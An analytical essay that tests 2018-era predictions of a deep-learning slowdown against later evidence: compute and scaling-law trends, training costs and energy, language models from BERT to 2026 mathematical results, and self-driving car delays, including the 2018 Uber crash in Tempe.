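Piekniewski put numbers to the argument in November 2019. If compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years from 2015 to 2019. Over the same period, he wrote, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet "had barely moved". He conceded that this was probably not the best measure but still found the contrast striking.

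The contrast between the two trends is much less striking when each is matched to the systems behind it. OpenAI's chart followed the largest training runs in any field, and by 2017 the largest was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. It used about 370 times as much compute as the image classifier Xception. Piekniewski would have needed to know how much compute was used to train image classifiers to show that compute no longer improved them.

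He had also assumed that the trend continued after the chart ended in late 2017. If it had, the largest training run of April 2019 would have used about 35 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about 65,000 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five, among the biggest projects of that spring, used 770, so most of the 10,000-fold increase had not happened.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of progress because it can't go above 100%. A classifier that improves from 98% to 99% gains one point but halves its mistakes. The best single network of late 2015, a ResNet, had a top-1 accuracy of about 81%, and by mid-2019 a network from Facebook had reached about 86%. The error rate therefore fell from about 19% to 14%, or by about a quarter. That is slow progress for four years, but more than "barely moved" suggests.

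The practical ceiling on ImageNet accuracy was also below 100%, because many photographs show several objects but carry only one label, and some labels are wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels in the standard test set were errors. ImageNet was approaching saturation partly because networks had learned most of what it could test.

### Scaling laws

The relation between compute and performance was easier to study in language, where text was plentiful and models were still far from the best possible score. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute.

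A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If *p* is always 100%, the loss is 0, and if it is always 5%, the loss is 3.0. When the researchers divided compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss followed

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

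where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. With 1,000 times the compute, the loss is multiplied by 1,000^−0.05, which is about 0.71, so it falls by 29%. A loss of 3.0 would become 2.1. In effect, the model would go from choosing among 20 equally likely words to choosing among about eight.

A sceptic could use this formula to argue that deep learning scales very poorly. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2²⁰). Someone who believed the formula would not expect a model 1,000 times larger to be 1,000 times as capable, and Piekniewski was right to mock that idea.

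An optimist could point out that the gains were predictable. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could train a few small models, extend the line and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it, which is unusual in research. The formula also has no point at which gains stop. But it doesn't include the price of compute or what a model with a lower loss can do for its users, and whether another 11% reduction in loss is worth ten times the money depends on both.

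Later work changed the details. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that Kaplan's team had put too much of the compute into larger models and too little into more text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's recipe called for a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann's called for about 3.2 times of each. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used about the same compute. Hoffmann's formula was

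*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and *A* and *B* are constants. The new term *E*, about 1.69, is a floor. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss.

Progress looks much larger when loss is measured from the floor rather than from zero. If *N* and *D* grow in the best proportion, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. With 1,000 times the compute, a model with a loss of 2.0 would improve to about 1.8. The total loss would fall by only 10%, but the part above the floor would fall by about 65%. Similarly, a gain of a few points of accuracy on ImageNet can remove a large share of the remaining errors. The exact loss figures are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and put the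 floor at about 1.8.

People argued about diminishing returns again in late 2024, when headlines declared that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025. Such disappointments are consistent with a power law, because each equal improvement costs more than the last. A buyer can find the latest improvement too small for its price even when the formula still holds.

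### Forecasts that compute would run out

If each gain needs many times more compute, progress depends on someone being able to pay for that compute. Several writers predicted that it would soon become unaffordable.

Ryan Carey made the most careful calculation in July 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every four to 12 years. Carey found that the cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, so either could keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years, even if it spent its whole budget on a single experiment. The American government could keep up for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak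 of the Manhattan Project. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years.

Carey treated these figures as upper bounds. They also cast doubt on a prediction by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a US House committee that the trend would continue for five years on existing hardware.

Training compute stopped doubling every 3.5 months well before anyone reached Carey's limits. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the old rate, compute would have grown more than 400-fold in the 31 months between them. Companies could have afforded far larger runs, since outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at a few million dollars, so money can't have been the reason. A likelier reason is that few researchers outside games yet had a task on which they expected such a large run to be worthwhile.

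In the Wired interview where he spoke of hitting the wall, Pesenti gave a lower limit than Carey's. He said a top experiment might cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that" (the remarks also appear in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*). He badly underestimated what companies would pay. By July 2026, the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, put its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

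Piekniewski expected the cost of electricity to limit AI's growth. In November 2019 he wrote that Koomey's law, the steady rise in the number of calculations a computer can do per unit of energy, was slowing noticeably. He concluded that power bills would grow with the models and that "the AI hyper-growth party will soon be busted by the utility company".

He was right that efficiency would not keep up. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI chips' efficiency at about 40% a year, much slower than the growth in compute, and the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest run now draws more than 100 megawatts, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. But electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, which cost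 about $19 million at an industrial price of 8 cents each, a small part of a budget of several hundred million.

AI companies have found it harder to get power delivered than to pay for it. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that delays in connecting data centres to the grid have held these companies back. Many have responded by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days this way, but nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply afterwards.

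*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) made the most theoretical case. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, then the best image classifier, had 480 million parameters for ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, compute grows with the square of the amount of data. In standard statistical theory, cutting the error by a factor of *k* takes about *k*² times the data, and therefore *k*⁴ times the compute. Halving the error would take at least 16 times as much compute.

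Reducing error took much more compute in practice than in theory. Thompson and colleagues later estimated that halving the error on ImageNet took more than 500 times the compute, so compute rose with roughly the ninth power of the improvement (2⁹ = 512). Even this steep rule undermines Piekniewski's 2019 argument. If image classifiers had really received 10,000 times more compute after 2015, their errors should have fallen by about 64% under this rule, from 19% to 7%. They fell only to 14%, as one would expect if most of that compute had gone elsewhere or never existed.

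*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* concludes that computational limits "will soon be constraining for a range of applications". For ImageNet, this was a reasonable warning. The team later extrapolated that reaching an error rate of 5% would cost $100 billion, a figure the computer vision blog Zbigatron called "just ridiculous". Nobody spent anything like that, and in 2023 the best networks still misclassified about 9% of the test photographs. But companies were free to stop paying for small improvements on an old benchmark, and they put their compute into language models, where increasing it further seemed more worthwhile.

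### Training compute up to 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. The total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. Language models thus did get the increase that Piekniewski had attributed to 2015–2019, but later and over a longer period.

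The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies often keep such figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. Grok 4 took about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had nearly eight years earlier, a doubling about every eight months. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 30,000 times as much as Grok 4's.

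Carey's assumption about prices has held up well. Since 2023, chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, performance per dollar grows tenfold in just under six years, within Carey's range of four to 12. With compute growing fivefold a year, the cost of a leading run should therefore rise by a factor of about 3.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5. The successor to a $300 million model would then cost more than $1 billion a year later, the ten-figure sum that Pesenti thought nobody could afford.

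Growth at this speed will also have to slow, and Epoch AI has identified two reasons it might do so within a few years. One is that part of the increase has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A company can't extend its runs indefinitely, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 for this reason.

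Leading laboratories have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training compute has grown since 2020. If training compute slowed to that pace, it would still increase almost a hundredfold in five years.

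## Evidence from language models

The strongest evidence against a technical wall came from software that processes text, which most of the forecasts hardly discussed. In May 2018 Piekniewski mentioned language only in an aside, saying that Google Translate had arguably improved but "still sucks". Marcus wrote much more about language, mostly as a warning, and compared using deep learning for open-ended language to forcing a square peg into a round hole. He argued that networks were good at sorting things into a fixed list of categories, but that the number of possible sentences or meanings is unlimited.

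### Learning from unlabelled text

Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, almost a year before Piekniewski's post. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every token's numbers with information from other tokens. In "the dog left the bone because it was full", the numbers for "it" need to draw more on "dog" than on "bone". The network calculates a relevance score *s* for each token it could draw on, and converts the scores into shares:

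share of a token = e^*s* / (sum of e^*s* over all the tokens)

If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a share of about 79%. Training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so nobody writes rules for them. This step, called attention, can run on every token of a training passage at once, whereas most earlier language networks worked through a sentence word by word. Transformers therefore make much better use of chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

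OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next token in a text. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything. A 1,000-word article provides about 1,000 training examples, while a photograph in ImageNet provided one and a person had to name the object in it.

Many sentences are easier to predict with some knowledge of the world or of another language. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from the web pages used to train GPT-2. On one page, somebody who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A network that learns to predict "parfum" there has learned some French, even though the page was not written to teach it.

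This method removed a limit that several critics had emphasised. Richbourg had compared the need for labelled examples to the shortage of expert knowledge that held back expert systems. Marcus put the need for large amounts of data first in a list of ten problems, and noted that Geoffrey Hinton was also worried about the reliance on labels. Marcus also considered training without labels, such as training a network to predict the next frame of a film. He thought this was useful, but he expected systems to need as much data as before and saw no progress towards open-ended inference.

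He was right that deep learning needed a lot of data, but unlabelled text was so plentiful that for years this hardly mattered. Hinton had become more hopeful by 2018. He said in a lecture that year that language systems worked much better with no linguistic knowledge built in. They ended up with plenty of it, he added, but "it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in an extract from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, Fortune, 2026).

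### BERT and GPT-2

In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google published *BERT*, which described a transformer of the same name with up to 340 million parameters. They trained it on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of these, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. They then trained it on labelled examples of each task it would be tested on, which took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The previous best score was 72.8, from OpenAI's first GPT model.

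OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 was tested without further training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) compares its scores with earlier records and human scores. The table shows some of these scores alongside BERT's.

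| Test | Model | Score | Previous best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (find the answer in a passage) | BERT | 93.2 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (the same, but some questions have no answer) | BERT | 83.1 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| SWAG (choose the likeliest continuation) | BERT | 86.3 | 78.0 | 85–88 |
| Winograd schemas (say what a pronoun refers to) | GPT-2 | 70.7 | 63.7 | over 92 |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | GPT-2 | 63.2 | 59.2 | over 95 |
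| Children's Book Test (choose a missing noun) | GPT-2 | 93.3 | 85.7 | 96 |

The SQuAD scores measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answers, and the others are percentages correct.

Every answer on the first test is a phrase in the passage, so a system can do well by matching words. BERT's score therefore does not mean that it read better than people. Marcus had cited a 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence to such passages lowered the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%.

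A less famous result in the same paper bears more directly on the forecasts. Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT of different sizes and tested them on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with only 3,600 labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with three layers to 87.8% with 24. They believed this was the first convincing evidence that very large models also help with tasks that have very few labelled examples. Piekniewski had thought that only simulated games could supply enough data to make extra compute worthwhile. BERT's extra data was ordinary text, and the task itself needed no more examples. The result also weakens Richbourg's warning about "tiny data", at least for written material, though it didn't help a military user with few photographs of its own tanks.

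In his October update, Piekniewski did not mention the BERT paper, which came out the same month. He quoted François Chollet, who had written that progress was the slowest in five years even though about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014.

GPT-2 did much worse on practical tasks than on predicting words. Radford and colleagues called its performance on such tasks "still far from use-able". They got summaries from it by adding "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of news articles. By the usual automatic measure, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were slightly worse than word-by-word translation with a dictionary. It correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions that people had typed into Google, while systems that could look things up answered 30% to 50%. Alec Radford,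 who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right.

### "Gibberish manufacturing machine"

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. In May 2019 Piekniewski conceded that the output looked reasonable, but he could not see how anyone would abuse it, or use it for anything "beyond amusement". He added that, until OpenAI released the whole model, people could just as well be typing the output.

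By November an outside researcher had copied GPT-2 and OpenAI had released the original. Piekniewski observed that the world had not ended and called the model "yet another gibberish manufacturing machine" that understood nothing of what it wrote. He recommended Marcus's criticism of it.

Later that month, Piekniewski (2019) fed GPT-2 pieces of his own articles and published the output in *The musings of a transformer*. He asked future historians to decide whether the AI of the 2010s impressed them or made them wonder what people had been thinking. The generated article moves from Uber and public transport to small satellites and then to a video of a little boy running across the floor, and it cites a 2004 paper on recognising cars. Near the end, GPT-2 wrote that if a network could be trained to understand language, "we would expect it to produce gibberish". The sentences are mostly grammatical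 but do not form a single argument.

He was right about the quality of the sample. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It took a few tries to get a good passage, and even on popular topics only about half the results were reasonable. But he was too quick to dismiss the risk of fake news, since a propagandist can throw away the bad results. According to an article from the research institute Brookings, GPT-2 could credibly imitate the New York Times, but people were more likely to use it to imitate fringe websites.

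### What a careful reader could have inferred

The useful evidence from GPT-2 came from comparing models of different sizes. Radford and colleagues trained four, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on almost every test. Even the largest model's error was still falling when training stopped, so it could have learned more from its training text. Readers in 2019 could not have predicted from these results that chatbots would become a large business.

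A sceptic could fairly have pointed to LAMBADA, where the four models scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, with each increase in size bringing a smaller gain than the last. The factual questions gave more reason for optimism. The largest model answered a dismal 4.1% correctly, but that was more than five times as many as the smallest model, which scored below 1%. Neither result indicated that improvement had stopped.

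There was also plenty of room to scale up further. Web archives held many times more text than GPT-2 had used, although much of it was poor, and training had taken a small fraction of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI expected more data and compute to improve the results, and named writing assistants and better dialogue systems as likely uses. A careful reader should probably have concluded that technical limits on language models were some way off, that useful products were possible but unproven, and that GPT-2 provided almost no evidence about funding. This weakened Piekniewski's argument, which depended on no new source of hope appearing while self-driving cars disappointed.

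Few experts drew even this conclusion with much confidence. At the main machine-learning conference in December 2019, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compared the field to a dog that had caught the car. Deep learning had solved some old problems quickly but did not seem well suited to many of the rest. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, said that "we have machines that learn in a very narrow way", as Mind Matters reported from Wired. His example was a system that excels at one video game and can't play any other. By then, GPT-2 could translate, summarize and answer quiz questions with a single set of weights, though it did all three badly.

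### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI tested the optimistic reading in 2020 with GPT-3, a network similar to GPT-2 but with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to the network's weights. The paper calls this in-context learning. For example, a prompt might contain a few English words with their French translations, then another English word on its own, and the most likely continuation is that word's translation. The researchers usually gave between ten and 100 examples, and larger models benefited more from them.

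Examples in the prompt help on LAMBADA by making the format clear. Most of GPT-2's mistakes there were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it, because nothing had indicated that the answer had to be the last word. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with a few completed passages in the prompt. On the factual questions, it got about 15% right without examples and 30% with them.

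In-context learning also answered part of Marcus's first criticism. He had made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and pointed out that a person can use it after hearing one definition. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for this. When the GPT-3 researchers told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sensible sentence using the word. This was a small, informal test, and GPT-3 had needed 300 billion tokens of training before it could learn a word so quickly.

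GPT-3 was still erratic. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of its failures. In one, they gave it a story about a person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person then died.

Models failed some tests because of how people worded the prompts. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" before the answer to each problem in a set of arithmetic word problems, and a later GPT-3 model's score rose from 18% to 79%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this technique and a related one that includes worked solutions in the prompt. A low score on one form of a test was therefore weak evidence that a model lacked an ability.

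In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test aspiring American lawyers must pass. Its previous model had scored 213, a clear fail. OpenAI put GPT-4 in about the top 10% of candidates, but Eric Martínez, then a researcher at MIT, showed in 2024 that this was misleading because the comparison group included many people who had already failed once. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 was about average, and it did worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions. That was still far better than GPT-2 could have done four years earlier.

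### Mathematics and software in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a strong test of the claim that language models produce only plausible gibberish, because one false step makes a proof invalid. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal.

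FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains harder problems, written by professional mathematicians. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He attributes the error partly to thinking in percentage points. If progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks negligible. GPT-2's score of 4.1% on factual questions had been easy to dismiss for the same reason.

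Software results also came earlier than forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that. The evaluation group METR measures the longest tasks, in working time for a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and the best systems reached that length in April.

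These benchmarks have known answers, so they don't test whether a model can discover anything new. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI presented it as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

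The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is on the same list. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

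That result rules out the possibility that deep learning was close to its limit in 2018, but it is weaker evidence about products. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses an October release in which OpenAI reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually have one. Customers were paying for other things, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion.

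### Which criticisms of 2018 still apply

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning's answers "often cannot be fully trusted", and this is still true. For First Proof (2026), thirty expert reviewers marked five AI systems' answers to ten research mathematics problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which used the same model but far more computation on each problem, solved nine for $1,888, about fifty times the cost. With only ten problems, Astra's seven correct answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

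A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none of the problems. Everything it submitted contained major errors, even though the scoring penalised wrong answers more than blank ones. The reviewers also judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work. A mathematician who relied on these systems would still have to check the argument and the references.

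A proof checker such as Lean removes the first of these burdens. It follows fixed logical rules and is not trained on data, so it is the kind of "symbolic" program that Marcus wanted researchers to combine with deep learning. The Riemann proof is good evidence for that combination, though Marcus had expected less from the neural network. Few other kinds of work have an equivalent of Lean. METR's measure also allows one failure in five, which may be acceptable for a programmer who reviews the code but not for software that runs unattended.

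Language models' ability also remains uneven. Marcus predicted that deep learning would do best in stable worlds such as Go, whose rules never change, and worse in politics and economics. Forecasting tournaments test this, because the questions concern events that have not yet happened. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every individual bot.

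So the prediction holds in a weaker form. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they forecast only about as well as skilled people. The gap between the two abilities is also getting harder to measure, because scores on the mathematics test FrontierMath are close to the maximum. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's newer test, which consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026.

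## Evidence from self-driving cars

By 2018, carmakers and technology companies had given investors many dates for the arrival of self-driving cars, whereas hardly anyone had promised them a useful language model by a particular date. The companies missed nearly all of their dates. Piekniewski and Marcus both thought such a failure could damage the rest of AI, so the self-driving industry is a direct test of whether one disappointing product can end a boom.

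### Promises and deadlines

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. A level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area or in certain conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. Tesla promised level 5, but Piekniewski (2021), in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, cites letters in which Tesla told California's regulator that the "Full Self-Driving" option it sold was only a level 2 driver aid.

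Optimism about self-driving cars predated the deadlines. Piekniewski found a 2013 interview in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that Google "basically has them working". After Tesla missed its date for the drive from Los Angeles to New York, Musk said in February 2018 that the company could have made the trip, but only with specialised code for that route. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and Tesla raised money the next month.

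| Company and year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | Never launched |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless ride-hailing in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first carried the public without a driver in 2022; GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |
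| Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | First public rides with no safety monitor in the car in January 2026 |

The forecasters were right that self-driving products would arrive later than the companies had promised. The delays are weaker evidence of whether the technology had stalled. In October 2020, Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix.

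### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Piekniewski thought the accident did more than anything else to puncture the AI bubble. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in November 2019, including a timeline of how Uber's software classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 miles an hour.

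| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
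| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software used an object's past positions to predict where it would go next, but whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the positions recorded under the old label. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still or following a lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design allowed for pedestrians only at crossings. Piekniewski quoted the NTSB: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

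Uber had also built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. That delay used up nearly all the time left. The safety driver was supposed to step in, but had spent much of the trip looking at a phone. Uber had the Volvo's own automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

A car braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

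This makes the crash poor evidence of a limit to deep learning. The sensors had found a solid object in good time, but engineers had written rules that discarded the object's history and delayed the brakes. A company could fix that without a new theory of intelligence. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak approach to safety. Piekniewski had made a similar point in 2018, when only the preliminary report was out, writing that people swerve around an obstacle before they know what it is, and that the only logical decision for the car was to avoid hitting it, whatever it was.

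Piekniewski also cited the NTSB's count of 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's self-driving cars, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

### Disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report every year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning that the car handed control to the driver or the driver took it. Sceptics liked these reports because they contained some of the few public figures on how well the cars worked. In his May 2018 post, Piekniewski noted that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a disengagement. He also saw no sign of exponential progress in the figures of "pretty much every big player".

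Nvidia was an odd choice because it was running a small test programme and had no taxi service to launch. It reported 109 disengagements in 505 miles for 2017, or one every 4.6 miles. Waymo's reports are a better guide to what the leading company could do.

| Year | Waymo's miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,128 |
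| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 114 | 11,154 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,219 |

In May 2018 the latest figure, for 2017, was only 9% better than the 2016 figure, so it was reasonable to think that Waymo's progress had slowed. The next report showed that the distance had doubled. Over the four years it grew more than tenfold, an average of about 80% a year, but growth was too uneven to extrapolate from any single year.

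The disengagement figures probably did not measure safety, because each company decides for itself which events to report. For 2018 Apple reported more than 69,000 disengagements, about one per mile. From July it also kept a separate count of "important" ones, and by that count the same cars went about 2,000 miles between such disengagements.

A company can improve its score for miles per disengagement by testing on quiet suburban roads, and will worsen it by seeking out difficult junctions to learn from. Safety drivers who are anxious about the score may also wait too long before taking over, which a regulator should want to discourage. The Chinese company Baidu had the best score for 2019, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, but that figure rested on just six events. With so few, the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

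Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. Let *m* be the miles per disengagement and *c* the share that would have led to a crash. Then

miles per crash = *m* / *c*

Police record about one crash for every 500,000 miles Americans drive. With Waymo's 2018 figure, a *c* of 1% gives 1.1 million miles per crash, which is better than human drivers' rate, and a *c* of 10% gives 110,000 miles, which is much worse. The reports don't include *c*. A car with nobody in the driver's seat also has no driver to take over, so this measure applies least to the companies that have made the most progress.

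### The long tail of rare situations

Piekniewski's best argument about driving, which did not depend on disengagements, was that nobody can simulate a situation nobody has thought of. In 2019 the startup Voyage planned to train its cars by reinforcement learning, which in practice meant training them in simulation. He replied that autonomy is all about "corner cases", strange situations that cause trouble because nobody anticipated them.

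Collecting more real driving data brings diminishing returns. Suppose strange events fall into five groups. Each kind of event in the first group occurs once in 100,000 miles, each kind in the second once in a million, and so on to once in a billion. Suppose also that each group contains ten times as many kinds of event as the one before, so that all five groups cause the same amount of trouble. A company that has driven a million miles has met most of the kinds in the first two groups. It must drive ten times as far to deal with the third, which removes only a fifth of the original trouble, and ten times as far again to remove the next fifth. Statisticians call this pattern a long tail.

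Erich Grunewald argued in 2023 that driving consists of many smaller tasks, and that a failure in any of them can spoil the whole trip. If a trip involves 100 tasks and the car does each correctly 99.9% of the time, it completes about 90% of trips without a mistake. Grunewald expected such a system to look almost ready for years before it was ready.

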